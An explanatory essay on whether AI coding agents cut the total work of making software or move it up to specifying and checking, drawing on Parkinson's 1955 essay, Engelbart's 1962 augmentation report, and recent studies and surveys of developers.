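# Do AI Coding Tools Reduce Work, or Move It to a Higher Level and Refill the Time Saved?

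## What would it mean for a coding tool to reduce work?

AI coding tools are programs that use large language models to write, change and test software from instructions in ordinary language. Since 2022, they have come to write much of the code that programmers used to write by hand. People disagree about whether the tools also reduce the human work of making software, partly because the facts are disputed and partly because people mean different things by "work".

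A programmer at an online shop might have one task for the day, a change to the checkout page. It would have taken eight hours a year or two ago, but takes two with an AI tool. Such reports are now common, and MIT Sloan quotes one of its economists, who hears from developers that they finish in minutes what once took a day. The programmer might use the six hours saved to do three more tasks of the same size, or might go home before lunch. The shop might conclude that one person can now do the work of four, and dismiss three. Or the programmer might start several tasks at once, hand each to a tool, and spend the day switching between them.

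### Four meanings of "less work"

A tool can reduce the effort that goes into each piece of software, as happened with the checkout task. It can also reduce the hours each person works, the number of people firms employ to make software, or work intensity, meaning how much effort and how many simultaneous tasks a person packs into each hour.

Three of these are tied together by simple arithmetic. Total work is the number of people multiplied by the hours each of them works. It also equals the number of pieces of software they make multiplied by the hours that go into each piece:

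people × hours per person = pieces of software × hours per piece

Suppose a software shop has ten programmers who each work 40 hours a week, and each new feature takes eight hours of human effort. They finish 50 features a week. Then a coding tool cuts the effort to two hours per feature. Whether the programmers work less depends on how many features the shop now wants and what its managers do with the time saved.

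| | Before the tool | Output doubles, shop cuts staff | Output doubles, shop shortens the week | Output grows 5.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of effort per feature | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Features per week | 50 | 100 | 100 | 270 |
| Programmers | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Hours per programmer per week | 40 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Total work, hours per week | 400 | 200 | 200 | 540 |
| Features each programmer has in hand at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

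In the right-hand column, effort per feature has fallen by three quarters, but the shop employs two more people, and everyone works five hours longer and juggles three features at a time. In this example, total work falls if output rises less than fourfold and grows if it rises more. The two middle columns have the same total work, but in one, half the staff lose their jobs, while in the other, everyone gets a 20-hour week.

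The equation leaves out work intensity, so payroll records do not capture it. Differences in intensity also make effort per piece harder to measure. Two hours supervising three agents may tire a person more than two hours of typing, so the fall from eight hours to two may overstate the saving in effort.

Data from real workplaces give a reason to keep the meanings apart. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering teams. The developers got 27.2 per cent more sets of changes accepted into their projects, but they also saved 19.6 per cent more code outside their normal hours. Anyone who looked only at output would have missed the increase outside normal hours. Multitudes did not prove that AI caused either change.

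### Levels of abstraction

Programmers have been handing detail over to tools for a long time. The level of abstraction is how far a programmer's instructions stand from the steps the machine executes. Suppose the task is to add up the prices in a customer's order. A processor can carry out only very small steps, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, or jumping back to an earlier step. Near that level, with readable names in place of the processor's own labels, the program looks roughly like this:

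```
        mov  total, 0
next:   add  total, [price]
        add  price, 4
        sub  count, 1
        jnz  next
```

To add up the prices in an order, an assembly program sets the total to zero, adds the price at the current memory address, moves four bytes along to the next price, lowers the count of remaining prices by one, and repeats until the count reaches zero. The programmer has to know that each price takes up four bytes and remember to handle empty orders. If the count starts at zero, the loop lowers it below zero before checking it, and keeps adding whatever is in memory.

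In Python, a high-level language, the same task takes one line: `total = sum(prices)`. Python finds the prices, stops at the last one and returns zero for an empty order. With an AI agent (a language model that can also read files, edit them and run programs), the programmer doesn't have to write even that line. Given a request such as "show the order total at checkout, leaving out refunded items", the agent can find the right files, write the code and test it.

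A higher level leaves more detail to the tool, and a request in English also leaves more decisions to it. Python's rules fix exactly what `sum` does, but the English sentence leaves open whether the total includes delivery and what to do if the shop has refunded only half the price of an item. Unless the programmer has thought of these questions, the agent will pick the answers, and somebody has to notice if they are wrong. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, considers the key skill to be instructing them confidently and then verifying, just as confidently, that they made the change correctly. Verifying a change doesn't have to mean reading every line.

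### From requirement to release

Writing code is one of several stages in producing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review their code. The sequence starts with a requirement, which is something new that somebody wants a program to do. At the shop, for example, the accounts department might complain that order totals still include refunded items. A colleague writes this up as an issue, an entry in the project's task list, where the team discusses what the total should include.

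A programmer then takes on the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the code where changes don't affect anyone else. The programmer saves the work in steps called commits, each with a short description, which the team can reverse later. Once the work looks complete, the programmer submits a pull request, a set of changes for others to review. In code review, colleagues inspect the changes and ask for corrections before merging the work into the main version. Later, the team packages that version, gives it a number and delivers it to users as a release.

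A tool may speed up one stage and leave the next as slow as before. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) likewise find that gains in coding do not fully pass through to output or employment.

### Three generations of tools

The tools differ in how many of these stages they cover. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used one, in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool. It suggested code as the programmer typed, based on the code and comments already in the file, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Autocomplete makes writing code faster, but people still do everything after that, from assembling a commit to releasing the product.

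Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer watches and approves the changes. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents because person and tool work at the same time. The agent produces whole files and can also help with later steps, such as summarising a change for the colleague who will review it.

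An autonomous agent, or "async" agent, takes a task and works on it without supervision until it is done. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A programmer assigns it an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and files a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies the programmer that there is work to review. The programmer's part is reduced to describing the task and judging the result.

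The two sorts of agent are no longer clearly distinct, since products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe a range from a developer approving each action to an agent receiving a bug report and submitting a complete pull request.

### What agents do in late 2026

AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated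 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are stronger at coding, where a computer can check the answer, than at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Willison's weblog has a good example of a checkable task. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used agents to rewrite it in another programming language. The change added more than a million lines. Bun already had a large set of tests, which could be run on the new version to check whether it behaved like the old one. Sumner spent most of 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and having Claude adjust the process that produced the code.

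The number of code changes has grown sharply. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. Willison cites GitHub's October announcement that developers and their agents now merge 220 million pull requests a month across the platform. A year earlier, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) gave a monthly average of 43.2 million. A few firms have also given agents the last stage, which Demirer and colleagues still assigned to people in May. At Spawn, which makes an online game, agents change the live product directly and ship new versions every hour, and the firm spends thirty times as much on AI as on payroll. Willison finds this hard to imagine for software where mistakes have more serious consequences.

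Most programmers use agents in some form. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90 per cent used agents at work at least weekly and 68 per cent used them daily. An April poll by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026) found lower daily use at work, at 37 per cent, up from 14 per cent in 2025, but it also covered students and academics. JetBrains weighted its answers to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow's annual survey cannot be assumed to be representative because, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, people choose to take part and mostly hear of it through the site.

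That annual survey still indicates what developers use the tools for. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of respondents who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and 61 per cent use it to find and fix errors. Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on.

### The two positions

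Hardly anyone in this debate denies that effort per piece of software can fall. The disagreement is over total work.

Some people expect the work to shrink. They argue that earlier tools still needed a person to write every program, whereas agents can write, test and repair programs, so each stage needs fewer human hours and a firm can get the software it wants from fewer people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) a month later that engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter." Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, applied the same idea to his company when he announced 4,000 layoffs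 that February and wrote that AI made "smaller and flatter teams" possible.

The other position is that effort moves up to specifying, directing and checking, and that new tasks fill the time saved. Addy Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, argues that every new layer, from assembly language to C to Python, was supposed to reduce the need for developers but led to more software, because projects that had not been worth their cost became worth doing. A startup that could maintain one product now maintains four. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the building, while deciding and delivering resist automation however capable the models become. This view draws on two older ideas, C. Northcote Parkinson's rule that work expands to fill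 the time available and Douglas Engelbart's programme of using better tools to take on harder problems. Laurie Voss, whom Willison quotes, takes the view furthest by assuming that reviewing, fixing and operating code will become as cheap as writing it. Voss still expects people to be busy finding out what users want, defining it precisely and making it pleasant to use, for an unlimited amount of software.

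## Does Parkinson's law explain why saved time fills up again?

People who expect AI tools to leave programmers as busy as before often cite Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed it in 1955, in a satirical essay about the civil service for The Economist. If the law holds for programmers, one who could finish the checkout change in two hours will spend all day on it. Psychologists have tested whether individual workers behave like this. Even if they do, the law doesn't explain why a programmer would finish in two hours and spend the six hours saved on other tasks.

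### The 1955 essay

Parkinson (1955) begins with an elderly lady who has all day to send a postcard to her niece. She spends an hour finding the card, another hunting for her glasses, half an hour looking for the address, an hour and a quarter writing, and 20 minutes deciding whether to take an umbrella to the postbox. She takes just over four hours to do a job that would take a busy man three minutes.

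The rest of the essay is about government offices. Parkinson says their staffs grow for two reasons. Officials want subordinates but not rivals, and they make work for each other. In his example, a civil servant called A feels overworked. He would lose his pension if he resigned, and sharing the work with a colleague, B, would give him a competitor for promotion. So he asks for two assistants, C and D, because a single assistant would share his work and soon his status, as B would have. When C complains of overwork, A gets him two assistants, E and F, and then has to find two more, G and H, for D.

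Seven people now do what A used to do alone, and all of them are busy. When a document comes in, E passes it to F, who drafts a reply. C rewrites the draft and consults D, who hands the matter to G. G then goes on leave and leaves it to H. When the reply reaches A, he deletes what C and H added and corrects the English. He ends up with the letter he would have written without any of them, and he goes home late.

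Parkinson's main evidence comes from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. It had 2,000 officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928, an increase of 78 per cent, while the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships. Parkinson considers whether aircraft and submarines had made the work more complicated, but points out that the dockyard officials, who would have dealt with new equipment, increased by only 40 per cent. The Colonial Office also grew, by 6.55 per cent a year between 1947 and 1954, as colonies became independent. In both departments, staff grew while responsibilities shrank, but the figures don't show that officials caused the growth by making work for each other, since other things could have kept them busy.

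The essay ends with a formula for the number of new staff a department will need each year, x:

x = (2kᵐ + p) / n

Here k is the number of officials who seek promotion by appointing subordinates, m is the hours the department spends answering internal memos, p is the years from an official's appointment to retirement, and n is the number of "effective units" the department administers. The units make no sense, as the blog post Dork Scratchings' *Parkinson's Law* points out. The formula adds years to a number of officials raised to the power of a number of hours. With ten ambitious officials and 100 hours of memos, it gives a department of ordinary size more recruits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

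Parkinson says that staff growth will "invariably" be between 5.17 and 6.56 per cent a year, however much work there is. The Admiralty's compound growth rate was below that range, at 4.2 per cent a year. Time magazine reports that Parkinson regarded the law as satire.

### Slack time and staff growth

Parkinson's essay makes two separate claims. The first is that a person who has more time than a task needs will take longer over it, which Parkinson calls "a commonplace observation". The second, which he names Parkinson's Law, is that the number of officials rises whether or not their work increases. Most people quote only the essay's opening sentence, so the name now refers to the first claim. A reader commenting on the blog of Cal Newport, who writes about working habits, complained that people seem to have stopped after the first paragraph.

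Parkinson's claim about staff growth is hard to apply to software firms. He limits his formula to public departments in peacetime, where nobody profits from cutting staff. A company's owners do profit from such cuts, and Block's 4,000 layoffs show that a firm can shrink when its chief executive believes AI has reduced the work.

The idea that officials make work for each other fits better. A programmer with an AI tool can produce far more text and code, and colleagues have to read it. The essay *Appearing Productive in The Workplace* extends Parkinson's law to output that language models can generate "without limit". In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 73 per cent of team leads dealt with AI-generated material from colleagues, compared with 50 per cent of other respondents, and the leads reported no more benefit from AI than the others did.

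### Experiments on excess time

The slack-time claim is easier to test. In an experiment that the psychologist Elliot Aronson and E. Gerard published in 1966, one group of students had five minutes to prepare a talk about smoking, and another had 15. Each group then did a similar task with no time limit. The students who had started with five minutes took about five, while those who had started with 15 took eight on average. They seem to have learned how long such a task takes and kept to that after the limit was removed. But a talk can always be improved, so the students who took eight minutes may have prepared better ones.

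Aronson and Landy (1967) and Bryan and Locke (1967) also found that people spent longer on a task when they had more time to do it. Bryan and Locke attributed this to people treating a time limit as a goal and setting their pace by it. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, count both studies as evidence for the effect, but add that little is known about when it occurs.

Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999) argued in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* that nobody had yet shown Parkinson's law in individuals without some flaw in the method. They asked students to judge four sets of photographs of faces, but told some students before the third set that the fourth was cancelled. These students spent longer on the third set than those who still expected a fourth. Two repeats of the experiment gave the same result, as did a version in which students judged unpleasant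 phrases.

The cancelled set freed time that the students had expected to spend working, as an AI tool does for programmers. But the students had no other task to move on to, whereas most programmers have a list of issues waiting.

Goswami and Urminsky got a weaker result with a task that has a fixed end. They gave 116 people the same digital jigsaw puzzle, with a limit of five minutes, 15 minutes or no limit. Everyone earned three dollars however long they took, and could leave once they had finished. The average times were 2.24, 2.75 and 2.23 minutes respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The people with 15 minutes took only 23 per cent longer than those with five, despite having three times as long. A larger experiment might have shown that this difference was not due to chance. A salaried programmer may have more reason to stretch a task than these people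 had, since programmers can rarely go home when they finish early.

Goswami and Urminsky then asked 602 other people to guess the results, with a bonus for accuracy. These people guessed that participants would take 3.49 minutes with the shorter limit and 6.89 with the longer one. They expected the longer limit to nearly double the time taken, and greatly overestimated its effect.

Managers may make the same mistake. *Parkinson’s Law Revisited*, a chapter in Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister's *Peopleware*, describes managers who rely on the law so heavily that they think only an impossible delivery date will get the work done. Research on deadlines gives them less support than it once did. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated a well-known 2002 study in which evenly spaced deadlines had reduced procrastination, and found that changing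 the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

### Do software tasks stretch to their estimates?

In software projects, the time available for a task usually comes from an estimate made before the work began. Goswami and Urminsky list *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) among the studies in which people who had more time spent more of it. Project records are harder to interpret. *The CESAW dataset* (2021), which analyses tasks from 45 software projects, found that the time taken matches the estimate more often than it matches any other figure. Work expanding to fill the estimate, as Parkinson's law predicts, would produce this pattern, but so would programmers hurrying to finish within the estimate.

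Derek Jones found a similar pattern in another company's records. Developers logged 44 per cent of the tasks they expected to take one hour as taking exactly one hour. Rounding must account for some of these, since about 90 per cent of the times logged for tasks of a few hours fall on a quarter-hour. Somebody who finished in 55 minutes may have written down an hour. In *Why is actual implementation time often reported in whole hours?* (2025), on his blog Shape of Code, Jones suspects that some developers stretch their tasks and others race to finish, but he sees no way to distinguish the two using estimates and logged times. He also could not find a solid paper on the slack-time claim, 70 years after Parkinson's essay.

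When an estimate does contain spare time, programmers may already have a use for it. *Buying time in software development* (2021) reports that developers and team leaders pad their estimates to keep a reserve in case something goes wrong, to improve quality, or to do other tasks, including work left over from earlier projects. A record might then show one task taking all eight of its estimated hours when the programmer also finished a second task in that time. Many projects have no spare time anyway. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reports that between 60 and 80 per cent of software projects run late.

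The best data on estimates and AI tools come from Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, Ukraine. Its records cover 4,271 tasks from March 2025 to October 2026 and show whether the person doing each task had access to a language model. Jones compares the two groups in *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (Shape of Code, 2026), leaving out the earliest months. The average task took 5.6 hours, and people with access logged only half an hour less per task than people without it. They logged eight hours more often than any other figure, and most logged times were close to the estimates.

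You would expect this if a tool saved several hours and programmers still let the task fill the day. But nobody recorded whether the people with access to the tool used it, and they may have had harder tasks. The estimates may also have been unusually accurate, because the studio now has a coding agent build a clickable prototype, which the client checks before anyone starts the real work. From the end of July 2026, most logged times were above seven hours, although the models had improved. The logged hours can't show whether the tasks had grown or people were taking longer over them.

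### From a stretched task to a new one

Suppose the slack-time claim is true, and a programmer has eight hours for the checkout change that now takes two. The programmer might spend the whole day on it, fussing over details like the lady with the postcard, or finish by mid-morning and make three more changes of the same size. Either way, the programmer works eight hours. In the equation from the first section, the hours per piece go back up to eight in the first case. In the second, they stay at two and the number of pieces quadruples.

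Whether programmers stretch their tasks or complete more of them matters for predicting jobs. If four programmers are each stretching two hours of work over a day, their employer could dismiss three of them and still get all its changes. If each is making four changes a day, dismissing three means losing 12 changes a day. Evidence that programmers stretch their tasks would therefore support those who expect AI to shrink the work.

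Writers who apply the law to AI mostly mean that new tasks fill the saved time. Dubach (2026), in *Does AI mean the demand on labor goes up?*, quotes Parkinson and adds an "AI corollary", that work expands to fill the capabilities available. Dubach can now build an app in a weekend that used to take months, and so builds six. The strongest objection to calling this Parkinson's law is that Dubach produces more apps, none of which takes longer than it needs to, while Parkinson's officials spend more hours producing the same letter.

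Dubach's example is closer to the Jevons paradox, which Dubach also mentions, than to Parkinson's law. In the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. Unhustle's *The Jevons Paradox in The Age of AI* combines the two ideas by describing work as expanding to fill "capacity" instead of time. This version of Parkinson's law is too loose to test, because any increase in output would confirm it.

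Reports from people who use the tools also suggest that they take on new tasks. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, respondents said they used coding agents largely for unfamiliar code, exploration, and tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly, though others might have agreed if asked directly. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes a study of a technology company where employees revived long-deferred tasks because AI could handle them in the background. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one firm submitted more pull requests per active day after adopting AI, although splitting the same work into smaller pull requests would also raise the count.

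A defender of the law could reply that software tasks have no clear limits. With six hours to spare, the programmer might handle partial refunds, write more tests and tidy the code nearby, and log all of it as part of the checkout change. Jones notes that developers regularly polish code that is already good enough. The task has then expanded, but the shop may have benefited from the extra hours, depending on whether customers ever ask for partial refunds. I expect the law to hold best for work like this, which can always be improved and which nobody is waiting for.

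Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that some of the time a tool appears to save has only moved, from writing to reading, or from the person who made a mistake to the person who finds it. A programmer who spends an hour reviewing the agent's checkout change is still doing the original task, so that hour was never free.

Employers also fill saved time on purpose. Fortune (2026) describes workplaces where an afternoon freed by AI is filled with the next assignment. It cites a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in which 60 per cent of employees felt pressure to use AI to be more productive. Parkinson's law is about time that nobody else has claimed, so it can't explain work that a manager adds. It also doesn't explain why the workers described in Harford's *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (2026) did small tasks during what used to be their breaks. Engelbart expected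 the new tasks to be harder than the old ones, and Parkinson's law doesn't explain why they would be.

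## Why did Engelbart expect better tools to lead to harder tasks?

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that people build difficult skills out of simpler ones. When a tool makes one of the simpler skills quicker or easier, people can use ways of working that used to take too much time or attention, and can then take on harder problems. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, wrote the report for the US Air Force's research office.

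Engelbart defined augmentation as raising a person's ability to understand a complex problem and solve it. He listed six kinds of improvement, and only two of them, understanding a problem sooner and solving it sooner, are gains in speed. The others are better understanding, better solutions, some grasp of situations that used to be too complex, and solutions to problems that seemed to have none. He both wanted and expected people to take on harder tasks, and he saw no shortage of them because he believed that the complexity of problems was growing even faster than population and output.

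### A person with tools, language, methods and training

Engelbart treated the person and the computer as one system. He wrote that people extend their natural abilities by four means. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language is the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols for them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses, and training is the practice needed to use the other three well. He abbreviated this as H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

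At the online shop from the first section, a coding agent would be a new artifact. The team's language includes its exact meaning of "order total", and its methods might include writing a test before the code. Engelbart did not expect an artifact to achieve much alone. He had sketched a machine for sorting and linking note cards, and thought that even if it went on sale the next day, people would have to do a lot of research to find methods that made use of it.

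Within this system, skills form a hierarchy. In Engelbart's example, a person writing an office memo plans it, develops the subject matter, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. Each step breaks down into smaller ones, and eventually into hand movements and operations that a machine performs unaided. The memo may itself be one step in organising a committee or changing a policy. According to Engelbart, nearly everything people think of as their day's work combines human steps with steps that an artifact carries out.

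To produce a memo, somebody has to decide which steps to take and when. Engelbart called this the executive capability. It consists of planning, selecting and supervising, which people do using habit, prejudice and intuition as well as methods they have learned. In the checkout change, a programmer uses it to decide that partial refunds matter, choose what to do first and judge when the change is finished.

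### The writing machine

In 1962, a writer who wanted to move a paragraph usually had to retype the page. Engelbart imagined an electric typewriter that printed each letter with a hidden code in the ink. The writer would pass a pencil-like sensor over any earlier line, and the machine would retype those words in the new draft. It would store what the sensor read, so the writer could scan a passage much faster than the machine could type it.

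Engelbart then worked out how this would change the rest of the writer's work. The writer could put together a trial draft from pieces of old ones, typing only the new words. Since rearranging was now easy, the first draft could be thoughts written down in any order. If it became a tangle, the writer could quickly make a reordered copy. This would let the writer follow more complicated lines of thought than before.

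Engelbart also expected easier redrafting to make new procedures worthwhile. His example is a set of special files that the writer uses and adds to during any piece of work. He called keeping them up to date an "extra burden", but a writer who no longer has to retype drafts can take it on. The files then make still more complex procedures possible.

Engelbart concluded that a change to one skill can spread through the whole hierarchy. It can spread upward when people reorganise their higher skills to take advantage of it, and downward when a new higher skill gives people a use for a simple ability that had not helped them before. For example, a writer who starts keeping files may find a use for a numbering system that would have been pointless with a single draft.

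Engelbart also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it. The writing was slower and less precise, it got larger when the writer hurried, and it tired the arm. He suggested that people who had only such pencils would make fewer calculations, write down fewer long arguments and sometimes give up trying to extend what they knew. The experiment supports only the claim that a clumsy tool makes writing harder, and Engelbart inferred the effect on people's ambitions.

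*AI Coding Assistants Don't Lighten the Load* (2026) gives a recent example from programming. A developer describes adding a security scan, which looks for weaknesses without running the program, to the automatic checks on a project's code. Six weeks earlier the developer had known nothing about such scans, and Claude suggested including one. The developer estimates that the job took 30 minutes and would have taken a month nine years ago. AI had made the setup quick, so the developer adopted a more demanding procedure, much as Engelbart's writer did with the files.

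### Planning as a burden

Engelbart's hierarchy lends support to people who expect programmers to move up to directing and checking, but he regarded direction as overhead. He compared the layers of planning above any task to a chain of contractors. Each contractor makes plans, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them, and only the workers at the bottom produce anything. If the workers somehow knew what to do and when, nobody would miss the contractors.

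In Engelbart's system, a single person has to act as all the contractors and also do much of the production work, so time spent on planning and record-keeping is taken from the work itself. He therefore expected a large gain even from a computer that only made the planning more efficient, because people would have more time and thought for direct work.

Coding agents have mostly done the opposite, taking over direct work and leaving people to supervise. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." In Engelbart's terms, such a team has fewer production workers and more contractors.

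Engelbart foresaw that planning might take up more of people's attention. Much of his report is a fictional demonstration by a researcher called Joe, whose group had once hurried through plans and definitions to "get on with the work". As their tools improved, they came to think that the planning might be the most important part. They started defining and linking their ideas more carefully, which took longer but simplified their arguments and let the computer do more for them.

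In one scene, Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category, so he starts a program that asks him a series of questions, each chosen according to his earlier answers. Joe remarks that "it is actually the computer that is now in the executive seat". After a little over a minute, the program gives him two possible names, a memory aid, a list of similar categories and a definition. But Joe decided to run the program, and he can still take the definition apart and change it, so the computer is in charge of only one procedure within work that he directs. A later section covers whether AI could take over planning the whole.

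### Why programmers came first

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers for nine reasons, several of which were about making experiments easy. Programmers can solve large, realistic problems alone, without much reference material. They write in languages with exact rules, so a computer can process their work, and researchers can test a finished program by checking whether it runs. Programmers were also used to computers and formal methods, and their work was hard enough to be a serious test of his ideas. The same qualities now help AI tools, which METR found strongest where a computer can check the answer.

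His last reason was that the researchers would need to write programs themselves. If they made programming easier, they could build the next tool faster. Engelbart called this the regenerative feature of his plan. He proposed having four to six people develop tools that would make them better at developing tools. He thought they could start without elaborate measurements because real gains should be obvious. They should turn to more scientific methods only if they saw no gains after a year or so. He thought they might produce "super-compilers" that would help a programmer and a computer work out an exact specification together.

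Jesse Vincent, a software entrepreneur, now works in much this way. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes how he turned his working habits into Superpowers, a set of instructions for Claude. Claude first asks about the task, then presents a design in short sections for Vincent to comment on. It then writes a detailed plan and carries it out a few steps at a time, writing tests before the code and checking its progress against the design.

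One of the first skills Vincent taught Superpowers was how to create new skills. When he wanted to add a way to manage several projects in parallel, he described it, and Claude wrote the instructions and adjusted the older ones to fit. To test a new skill, Claude makes up a task the skill should help with, confirms that it can't do the task without the skill, and then tries again with it. Every improvement to Superpowers can therefore make the next one easier, as Engelbart intended.

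Newman reports that people who work like this often call it exhausting. They direct several agents at once and can't settle into a routine because they automate anything routine. He also warns against generalising from them, because the projects he knew of were new and small, and unusually able people had chosen tasks that suited their tools. He had no measurements of how much faster they worked. He says some teams now deliver an improvement in their own productivity each week instead of a piece of finished work, so they could stay busy for months without giving users anything more.

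### What Engelbart did not claim

Engelbart's report is about what people could become capable of. He did not predict how long they would work or how many would have jobs. He called for more research, arguing that the ability to solve problems may be a society's most important resource. In a version published as a book chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), he added that readers should treat the framework as tentative and not as "a detailed prediction".

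Engelbart noted that specifying a complex process would take a "formidable number of man hours" without programming languages such as Fortran, which let people describe a calculation in fairly natural terms. Joe gets through many more useful steps in an hour than his visitor would, and spends about five minutes of each hour reviewing how he works. He finds the work absorbing, and his hours may well be more intense than his visitor's, but Engelbart doesn't say whether Joe works more hours.

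Engelbart argued that the writing machine would permit more complex thought, not that people must spend the time they save on something harder. Its owner could also use it to write the usual memo faster and stop work earlier.

### The combined argument

To get from Engelbart's hierarchy to a claim about total work, you have to add a reason why people don't go home. Parkinson offers one, since his officials multiply and make work for each other, and more recent writers add employers and competition. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

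1. A tool reduces the human effort that goes into a lower-level process, such as writing code.
2. The saving is real, because using the tool and checking its output take less effort than it saves.
3. Higher-level processes, such as specifying, designing and finding out what users want, can absorb at least as much effort as the tool frees.
4. Habit, employers, rivals or curiosity direct the freed effort into those processes.
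5. Total work therefore does not fall.

The words "at least as much" matter because total work falls if higher-level work grows by less than the time saved. Suppose the shop's ten programmers work a total of 400 hours a week and spend half of that time writing code. A tool cuts the writing from 200 hours to 50, which frees 150. If specifying, designing and checking grow by 150 hours, total work stays at 400. If they grow by only 100, it falls to 350, enough to shorten everybody's week by five hours or to dismiss one programmer. Effort has moved to a higher level in both cases, so evidence that programmers now do more planning and less typing doesn't show whether total work has fallen.

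The claim that the tool saves coding time is wrong if similar software takes as many human hours to write with the tool as without it. The best test would be to give the tool to programmers chosen at random. Lopopolo's team estimates that it built its product in about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents, reports that Anthropic told investors its engineers' average daily volume of code in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Some of that code may do little that users need.

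Reviewing and repairing the code could also take up the time saved. To check, researchers would have to count everyone's hours from the first request to the release, including those of colleagues who read the code. Engelbart knew this problem from the note cards he had used for eight years to organise his ideas. He described spending time and energy on handling them in return for the help they gave him.

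Neither of these objections, even if correct, would support the prediction that work will shrink, because a tool that saves no effort doesn't reduce the hours firms need. The dispute therefore depends on whether enough higher-level work exists and whether anyone assigns people to do it.

The claim that higher-level work can absorb the time saved would be wrong if firms ran out of useful work of that kind. Their lists of requests would empty, and further design or research would make no difference to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a ladder of tasks at the company. New employees fix a button reported as broken, more experienced ones investigate why a network is slow, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. Programmers could climb this ladder as Claude takes over the lower tasks. But a team that needed ten people to carry out its plans may need fewer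 to make them, and some of the ten may lack the training.

The claim that saved time goes into higher-level work would fail if firms cut staff or hours while they still had useful work of that kind to do, because owners would then be taking the saving as profit, or workers taking it as leisure. Engelbart said little about this, beyond expecting "competitively minded individuals" to want the better tools once they had seen them at work. Anthropic's Boris Cherny gives curiosity as a motive. With the tedious work gone, he told Fortune, "I get to think about what I want to build next." In *AI Coding Assistants Don't Lighten the Load*, the developer who added the security scan reports that each hour of automated work creates ten more hours of demand for the resulting products. That ratio is an impression from one career, and Cherny works at a fast-growing company, so we can't infer from either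 what a firm with flat sales would do.

### The same result or a better one

Parkinson and Engelbart would both expect the shop's programmer to spend all day on a checkout change that needs two hours, but for different reasons. Parkinson predicts more effort for the same result, as with his official's letter, while Engelbart expects the extra effort to improve the result. For example, the programmer might try three designs for the page, watch customers use them and keep the one that confuses the fewest people.

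Timesheets would look the same in both cases, but an experiment could distinguish them. Some programmers would get two hours for the change and others eight, all with the same AI tool. Customers would then try the finished pages without knowing which group had made them. They should notice no difference if Parkinson is right, but prefer the eight-hour pages if Engelbart is right, at least once the programmers have learned to use the tool well.

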